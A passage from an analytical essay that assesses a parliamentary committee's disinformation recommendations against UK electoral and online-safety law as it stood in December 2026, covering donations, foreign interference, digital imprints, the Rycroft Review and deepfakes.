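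The outcome nevertheless gives some support to the committee's wider complaint about the law. The Isle of Man is outside the UK, and a company based only there is not a permissible donor. But its owner could lawfully borrow from it and give the money in his own name, so Banks broke no law by doing so. The Electoral Commission said the case had exposed an apparent weakness in the law that let overseas funds into British politics.

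### The Constitutional Research Council and the DUP

The committee made less progress investigating a smaller sum. The Constitutional Research Council, a little-known funding group based in Scotland, gave £435,000 to the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), a Northern Irish party that campaigned to leave the EU. It was the biggest political donation in Northern Ireland's history. The DUP spent £425,000 of it on referendum advertising, much of which appeared outside Northern Ireland.

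Collins's committee wrote twice to Richard Cook, the council's chairman and only named office holder, asking where the money had come from. Cook would not name the source. He replied on 5 November 2018 that he was "greatly amused" by the letter and accused the committee of spreading "fake news and disinformation" about him.

The Electoral Commission could not name the source of the gift either. Parliament had long allowed parties in Northern Ireland to keep their donors' names secret, because supporters feared violence if they were identified. The law changed for donations made from July 2017, but the Commission still could not disclose information about earlier ones. Claire Bassett, its chief executive, told the committee that this was "deeply regrettable". When the committee asked whether the gift and a £280,000 advert in the Metro newspaper in London were part of a common plan, her colleague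 Louise Edwards said that any answer would break the law.

Bassett did say that the Electoral Commission was "satisfied that the donors were permissible". Edwards explained that the Commission had to verify the party's donation reports, and that the secrecy rule would no longer apply if it found an impermissible donation. Its continued silence therefore suggests that the gift passed the check.

The donation passed the check, but the public cannot tell from that whose money it was. The council is an unincorporated association, which is a group of people who have not formed a company. Such a group can be a permissible donor in its own right if it is based and active in the UK. The Electoral Commission said it had used "a range of sources", but could not tell MPs whether it knew who was behind the gift.

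The committee went further than this evidence allowed when it said it believed that the council had "deliberately and knowingly" exploited a loophole to avoid naming its source. Cook's refusal and the use of a Northern Irish party to buy adverts in England are consistent with that motive. But the committee admitted that it could not investigate where the money had come from, and it had no direct evidence of why the council chose the DUP.

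Its proposed remedy, which supported the Electoral Commission's request to open the records back to 2014, was sound. Publication might expose donors who had believed their names would stay secret, but Parliament had already legislated in 2014 so that ministers could later allow publication of donations made from that January. Anyone who gave in 2016 therefore had reason to expect that their name might be published.

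### Small sums from abroad

Banks and the DUP had to report their large sums to the Electoral Commission, but smaller amounts could enter a campaign without anyone having to report or check them.

A foreign buyer could pay for adverts directly as long as it spent less than the registration threshold, which was £10,000 in the referendum. The Internet Research Agency spent $0.97 and could have spent thousands of pounds more without crossing that threshold.

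The committee's recommendation did not quite address this gap. The committee asked the government to review the rules so that foreign interference "in the form of donations" could not happen, but the law already barred foreign donations above £500. A foreigner who buys an advert directly is not making a donation, so tighter donation rules would not have stopped the purchase.

Small donations were a separate problem because campaigners did not have to check who had sent gifts of £500 or less. Online payment services such as PayPal made it easy to send many small gifts quickly from abroad, which would have been laborious by cheque. A foreign donor could divide £50,000 into 100 payments of £500 under different names. Deliberately splitting a gift to avoid the checks could be an offence, but enforcement depended on somebody noticing the pattern.

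The Brexit Party, which Nigel Farage led into the European elections of May 2019, raised much of its money in small sums through PayPal. The Electoral Commission visited the party's offices that month and reported in June that its fundraising system left it at high risk of accepting impermissible donations. The finding concerned the party's checks, and the Commission did not say that the party had received foreign money. Because it was about fundraising in 2019, the finding shows a weakness in the rules but not who paid for the 2016 referendum campaigns.

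### The Russia report of 2020

In November 2017, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told MPs he had seen no evidence that Russia had played any role in British votes: "not a sausage. Nyet." The exchange appears in *Russian Interference in British Politics*, a report by the campaign group Open Britain. Less than three years later, when Johnson was prime minister, another parliamentary committee examined how hard the government had looked for such evidence.

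The members of the Intelligence and Security Committee oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ and see highly classified material, which gives their report *Russia* (2020) an authority that the reports of Collins's committee lack. They published only a short, redacted summary and withheld a longer annex, because they expected Russian intelligence to study whatever they released.

The Intelligence and Security Committee reported that the government appeared not to have "seen or sought evidence of successful interference" in the referendum. When the committee asked MI5 for written evidence, MI5 at first sent six lines of text. The committee asked the intelligence agencies to assess what Russia had done in 2016 and to publish a summary. The government replied that it had seen no evidence of successful interference and that a retrospective assessment was unnecessary. Ministers were still relying on the word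 "successful", which Collins's committee had challenged in 2018, and they now had to defend it against MPs and peers who had seen secret intelligence.

Mark Kieran, Open Britain's chief executive, argues in *Russian Interference in British Politics* that the government never looked into the question, while the United States, France, Canada and the European Parliament investigated and reported within two years. His group grew out of the official Remain campaign, but the contrast is reasonable. Another group, The Citizens, backed a legal challenge that reached the European Court of Human Rights. In July 2025 the court found that the UK had not breached the right to free elections, and gave governments wide discretion over how to respond to interference.

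### The statements of October 2026

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, told the podcast The Rest Is Politics that October that he had asked on taking office whether Russia interfered in the referendum. He said he had received a "clear answer" that it did, as Self reported in *Russian attempts to interfere in Brexit vote failed, Foreign Office minister says* (2026). Burnham, who had campaigned to remain, did not say whether the interference had changed the result.

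Andy Burnham's colleagues quickly narrowed his claim about Russia's role, as the Irish Times' *Downing Street trying to play down Andy Burnham comments on Russia's role* (2026) describes. On 12 October Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, said Russia had tried but had not succeeded, and that "the result is the result". Burnham's office said he did not think the interference had affected the outcome, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Says Brexit Result Was Legitimate Despite Russian Interference* (2026).

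The same day, Burnham (2026), in *PM statement to the House of Commons*, confirmed plans for a National Centre for Information Defence. He also told MPs that Russia had tried to interfere in the 2019 general election and that it was "inconceivable that this was the first time". That is a plausible inference about Russian habits, but evidence from 2019 cannot prove that Russia interfered in the 2016 referendum.

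Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, called Russia "aggressor number one" in his annual speech on 13 October, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), which notes that Russia denies hostile acts in Britain. He took questions from journalists afterwards, and *MI5 chief confirms Russian interference in Brexit referendum* (Black, 2026) reproduces The Independent's account of his answers. McCallum said that RT and Sputnik "came in pretty strongly around the referendum" and that trolls and bots had attempted some interference. He distinguished between "interference attempted and outcome swayed", and spoke of the "comparative unimpressiveness" of the trolls' work.

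Enikos' *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that McCallum said there was no evidence that the Kremlin had materially affected the result. This is weaker than saying that the Kremlin had no effect, which nobody could prove for the reasons the committee gave in 2019.

McCallum's statement supports the committee's claim that Russia tried to influence the referendum. His endorsement adds some support because he has access to secret intelligence, but he based these remarks on the public record and named the committee's own report as part of it, so he was largely confirming evidence the committee had already published. The former diplomat Arthur Snell complained about the "media uproar" over a claim he thought should be uncontroversial. Snell (2026), in *On Russia, Brexit and an inability to talk to the public*, quotes a pro-Brexit group, Britain Unbound, which called Burnham's words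 "another crude attempt" to undermine the 2016 decision.

The Intelligence and Security Committee offers the best support for the committee's complaint that ministers had not investigated properly. The committee's more alarming language has less support. Its Interim Report called disinformation "unconventional warfare", but McCallum warned that exaggerating the trolls' power, by making them "look 10ft tall", would itself help Russia. Neither he nor Burnham is reported as saying that foreign money had reached the Leave campaigns.

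## The Elections Act 2022 and the law that followed

The government introduced its Elections Bill on 5 July 2021, more than two years after the committee's Final Report. Three days later Collins opened the Westminster Hall debate in which he set out his two principles. He told MPs that he had discussed the Bill with the minister and her officials months before they published it, and he welcomed its provision for digital imprints as "a very necessary reform". The Electoral Commission had long been asking for digital imprints, so the idea was not his.

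Collins spent much of the speech asking for further measures, according to Parallel Parliament's record. He wanted common rules on advert archives, rather than leaving them to each platform's policies, and standard tools to let people check why a campaign had targeted them. He wanted the Electoral Commission to be able to make preliminary inquiries, because technology companies would not co-operate until it had opened a formal investigation. He also asked how the law would deal with a deepfake, a synthetic film of a politician saying something they had never said, that appeared on the eve of an election.

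Collins's most far-reaching suggestion was that a platform running an illegal foreign advert should be committing an offence, as well as the buyer. He compared platforms unfavourably with banks, which have to look for fraud without waiting for a complaint. He also told MPs that foreign buying of adverts aimed at UK voters "would be an offence". This overstated the law at the time, because electoral law contained no specific offence of that kind for spending below the registration threshold.

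### What needs an imprint

The Elections Act became law on 28 April 2022. Its imprint rules, which took effect on 1 November 2023, are stricter for paid adverts than for unpaid posts.

Anyone who pays to place a political advert online must label it, however little they spend and whatever the time of year. Under the Act, an advert is political if it is reasonable to think its aim is to make the public support, or stop supporting, a party, a candidate or an elected politician, or to influence a referendum. This includes adverts for or against a category of candidates, such as those who favour a particular policy.

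An unpaid post needs an imprint only if it comes from a party, a candidate, an elected politician or a registered campaigner and is campaign material for an election, a referendum or a petition to recall an MP. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* explains that private individuals can post their opinions without one.

The imprint must give the name and postal address of the promoter (the person who causes the material to be published) and of anyone the promoter is acting for. It must be readable or audible on any device. It must be part of the advert or post where reasonably practicable; otherwise, readers must be able to reach the details directly from the material, for example through a link.

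Suppose a tenants' group in Leeds that has not registered with the Electoral Commission pays Facebook £50 for an advert urging local people to vote against a councillor. The advert needs an imprint with the group's name and address. If the group posts the same message on its own page without paying, the post needs no imprint, even if thousands of people share it. If the group registers, as it must once it spends more than £10,000 in a regulated period, both the advert and the post need one.

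The Act might not have required an imprint on Mainstream Network's adverts. They asked people to lobby their MPs against a government plan, and changing government policy is not among the purposes the Act lists. The organisers would have needed an imprint only if a regulator or court had read the adverts as an attack on Theresa May or on the MPs themselves.

Parliament also set no minimum spend. A resident who pays £20 to promote a post against a councillor must publish a name and an address, which can be a PO box. Paying to promote an objection to a planning application requires no imprint, provided the advert does not campaign against a politician.

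Breaking the rules is a criminal offence, and the Electoral Commission and the police share enforcement. Voters first saw the new imprints across the UK at the local elections of May 2024 and the general election that July. The exemption in the Leeds example has since proved hard to defend, because under the 2022 rules a campaign with a large following could reach as many people as a paid campaign without buying adverts, and stay anonymous. The government now wants to apply the rules to unpaid campaign material from unregistered groups.

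### Foreign spending and overseas donors

The Act also reduced how much foreign campaigners could spend. Previously, a company in Texas could spend £15,000 on adverts aimed at voters in England during the regulated period before a general election, because that was below the £20,000 registration threshold. The Act set a limit of £700 for anyone who is not eligible to register as a campaigner, so the same purchase is now illegal.

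This substantial change covered direct spending, which the committee's recommendation on foreign donations had not. But £700 still buys a lot of Facebook adverts, and the limit applies only during a regulated period. A foreign buyer could have paid for the whole Mainstream Network campaign without exceeding the limit.

The Act also, however, allowed more people living overseas to donate to British parties. It removed the rule that British citizens lost their vote in general elections after 15 years abroad. Anyone on the electoral register can be a permissible donor, so those who registered could now give unlimited sums. Citizens who can vote should arguably be able to donate, but a regulator in London will find it harder to check where a donor in Dubai or Singapore got the money.

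### The strategy and policy statement

Collins and his committee had wanted a stronger Electoral Commission. The Act instead confirmed that the Commission could not bring criminal prosecutions, and let ministers give it a strategy and policy statement setting out the government's priorities for elections. The Commission must "have regard to" the statement, which needs Parliament's approval.

Ministers argued that the Electoral Commission had wide powers and too little accountability. Other regulators, including the communications regulator Ofcom, work under similar statements. The power did not let ministers order the Commission to open or drop a particular investigation.

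The comparison with Ofcom is weak, however, because the Electoral Commission regulates the governing party and its rivals. A government with a Commons majority can usually get its statement approved, so one party in an election can set priorities for the body that regulates them all. Lord Evans, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, described the power as "like giving a toddler a gun", according to Unlock Democracy's *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*, a campaign letter to peers. Even if ministers never interfered in a case, voters might reasonably doubt the Commission's decisions about a party whose ministers had written the Commission's priorities.

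### Foreign interference becomes an offence

The National Security Act 2023 went further than the spending limit because it applies all year round, however much is spent. It created an offence of foreign interference with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors must show that the conduct was linked to a foreign power, for example because the person acted on its behalf, and that it involved coercion, misrepresentation or another crime. They must also show that the person intended the conduct to have a harmful effect, such as interfering in how people take part in politics, or was reckless about whether it would.

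A Russian intelligence officer who poses online as a nurse in Yorkshire to influence an election could therefore commit the offence without spending anything. A foreign newspaper would not commit it by publishing an honest editorial under its own name. RT and Sputnik's referendum coverage would be a harder case, because they published openly but the Act also treats some misleading presentation of information as misrepresentation. The offence also does not cover a foreign billionaire who buys adverts for private reasons and has no link to a state.

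The offence matters more through the Online Safety Act 2023 than through prosecutions, because prosecutors will rarely get a foreign intelligence officer into a British court. The Act lists it as a "priority" offence, so platforms must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering content that amounts to the offence and to remove it quickly when they learn of it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. This partly answers Collins's question about platform liability, but breaking the £700 spending limit is not a priority offence, so platforms have no equivalent duty to look for adverts that break only that rule.

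On 3 November 2026, two years after losing his seat, Collins gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The transcript, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), records his complaint that Ofcom was reading its powers too narrowly. He said Ofcom had told the committee that platforms had no obligation to search proactively for illegal content, but that the Act "clearly says that there is a duty to prevent access". Sir Jeremy Wright, who had been culture secretary during the disinformation inquiry, agreed that the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take.

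Collins was speaking about illegal content in general, but the dispute is especially important for foreign interference. Users can report a threat they receive, but they usually do not know when a false identity has deceived them, so platforms that wait for reports will miss the most successful fakes.

Proactive searching can mistake ordinary people with strong opinions for covert state accounts, because the two can look very similar. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which Ofcom set up under the Act, counts foreign interference among the specific harms worth tackling, but warns that overreacting to disinformation may be a greater threat than disinformation itself. Platforms can reduce that risk by looking for evidence of coordination and false identity rather than policing opinions.

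### The Rycroft Review

In December 2025 the government asked Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, to review foreign financial interference in politics. A court had just jailed Nathan Gill, a former leader of Reform UK in Wales, for taking bribes to make pro-Russian statements. The Rycroft Review (2026), published on 25 March, contains 17 recommendations. Rycroft found "no immediate crisis of democratic legitimacy" and thought the effect of interference was hard to measure, but he considered the threat serious enough to need quick action.

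Several of Rycroft's proposals resemble what Collins or the committee had asked for. Rycroft wanted the Electoral Commission to be able to require any information it reasonably needed for its work from anyone who might hold it. That would address Collins's complaint about companies that refuse to help before a formal investigation. Rycroft also recommended replacing the £700 allowance with a complete ban on foreign-funded political adverts, and making imprints show who had paid. He proposed requiring non-party campaigners to use money from permissible donors and report it throughout the year.

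The government accepted all 17 recommendations in July 2026. But the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *The Rycroft Review* (2026), its formal response, promises only consultation and further work on non-party campaigners. Ministers reasonably feared burdening ordinary campaign groups, but for now the reforms largely exclude the type of organisation that most worried Collins, a new group with no party logo and unexplained money.

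### The Representation of the People Bill

Ministers are putting most of the changes into the Representation of the People Bill, which had its second reading in the Commons on 2 March 2026. It reached the Lords in September, and peers were still examining it in committee at the end of November. Its provisions are not yet law, although some will apply retrospectively.

The Bill would limit British citizens who live abroad to £100,000 a year in political donations and loans. The cap applies to donations made on or after 25 March 2026, so that donors cannot rush large gifts through before the Bill passes, and parties will have to return donations that exceed it. Someone who moves back to Britain stays under the cap until they have been in the country for a full calendar year. The government's reasons are that overseas money is hard to trace and that these donors' wealth is taxed elsewhere. The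 cap limits how much each donor can give but does not identify the source of the money.

A clause that ministers moved on 2 September, printed in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), would ban donations to parties in cryptoassets such as Bitcoin. It treats any such donation as if it came from an impermissible donor, so the party cannot keep it. In his 2021 speech, Collins had quoted Ellen Weintraub, a member of the US Federal Election Commission, who warned that such technologies could "entirely mask where the money is coming from". A donor could still sell Bitcoin and give the proceeds in pounds, so ministers intend to make donors above a threshold declare whether their money came from cryptoassets, and to make recipients carry out extra checks if it did.

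The rules on company donations are also due to change. Collins had told MPs that the Committee on Standards in Public Life's proposal to limit a company's donations to its recent UK profits was "worthy of consideration", but the 2022 Act did not include it. The government first proposed a test based on revenue. Rycroft pointed out that this left loopholes, and ministers now plan to use post-tax profits over five years. This test should be harder to get around, because a shell company can pass large sums through its accounts without making a profit.

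The government has also said it will raise the Electoral Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. That is almost twice the highest estimate of what Mainstream Network spent on Facebook in 2018, but a group with no assets may fail to pay.

Clause 78 of the Bill would abolish the strategy and policy statement. Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, has given notice that she will oppose the clause. Lord Doyle has proposed extending the ban on political advertising on television and radio to services such as YouTube and smart speakers (UK Parliament, *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73*). Collins and his committee had mostly wanted to make such adverts transparent rather than ban them.

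The law is becoming very difficult to follow. *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026), an article for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, reports that the government has tabled almost 300 amendments to its own Bill. One, on declarations by overseas donors, runs to five pages. Vijay Rangarajan, the Electoral Commission's chief executive, told MPs in November that the Bill would "close off very long held weaknesses" but that several of its finance provisions needed strengthening. He also worried about the short time to train parties and volunteers. Complicated rules favour campaigns that can afford lawyers over the small groups that ministers say they want to protect.

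### The committee's recommendations in December 2026

The table compares the committee's main recommendations with the Elections Act and with the position four years later. Many of the recommendations had other supporters, so an "enacted" entry does not mean the committee caused the change.

| Recommendation | Elections Act 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imprint on paid political adverts | Enacted | In force since November 2023; ministers want to cover unpaid material from unregistered campaigners |
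| Show who sponsored an advert and its country of origin | Partly enacted: promoter's name and address | Ministers accept that imprints should show who paid |
| Define online political advertising, including adverts with no party sponsor | Partly enacted | Definition does not expressly cover campaigns about policy alone |
| Independent public advert repository | Not enacted | No statutory repository |
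| Separate category for digital spending | Not enacted | Ministers have promised to modernise the spending categories |
| Longer regulated period | Not enacted | Consultation promised on rules for non-party campaigners |
| Ban on lookalike audiences and a minimum audience size | Not enacted | No ban; the committee left both out of its Final Report |
| Statutory code on personal data in campaigns | Not enacted | The ICO has issued non-statutory guidance |
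| Power for the Electoral Commission to demand information from social media companies | Not enacted | Ministers have accepted Rycroft's similar proposal |
| Fines based on turnover | Not enacted | Ministers plan a fixed maximum of £500,000 |
| Power for the Electoral Commission to challenge election results in court | Not enacted | No such power |
| Power to stop illegal campaigning from abroad | Partly enacted: £700 spending limit, but no power to intervene | Foreign interference is a crime; ministers accept a ban on foreign-funded adverts |
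| Stronger rules against foreign donations | Not enacted | Overseas cap and cryptoasset ban before Parliament |
| Independent regulator and duty of care for social media | Not enacted | Largely enacted by the Online Safety Act 2023 |

The advert repository is the most important omission. The Electoral Reform Society argues that an archive covering all platforms would let regulators and the public find misleading campaigns. Without a legal duty, platforms can decide which adverts to keep and for how long, as Collins complained in 2021.

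### Deepfakes

Parliament has still not fully answered Collins's question about deepfakes. In a Lords debate on the Bill, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on 1 December that the government refused on the grounds that there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real online.

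The peers had recent examples. In October 2025 a fake video showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the Irish presidential election, which she went on to win. The same month another video falsely showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported the video to the Metropolitan Police, who told him it did not meet the legal test for a crime.

Existing law covers only some of these cases. The Online Safety Act deals with sexual deepfakes. A politician can also sue for defamation, but suing is slow, expensive and of little use against an anonymous account. It is also an offence to make a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election. A fake film of a candidate taking a bribe might break this law, but a fake announcement of a new tax policy probably would not.

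The government's reason is a good objection to making platforms detect and delete every deepfake automatically, but a less convincing one to any ban at all. Collins had asked what should happen once somebody had proved that a film was fake, and Freeman knew he had not changed parties, so he did not need detection software to identify the fake. A narrow offence could cover people who knowingly publish a fabricated recording of a candidate to mislead voters, with an exception for satire. Police and courts would still struggle to act in the last days of a campaign, when a fake can do the most damage. Imprints would help little, because a private individual who posts a deepfake without paying to promote it does not have to include one.
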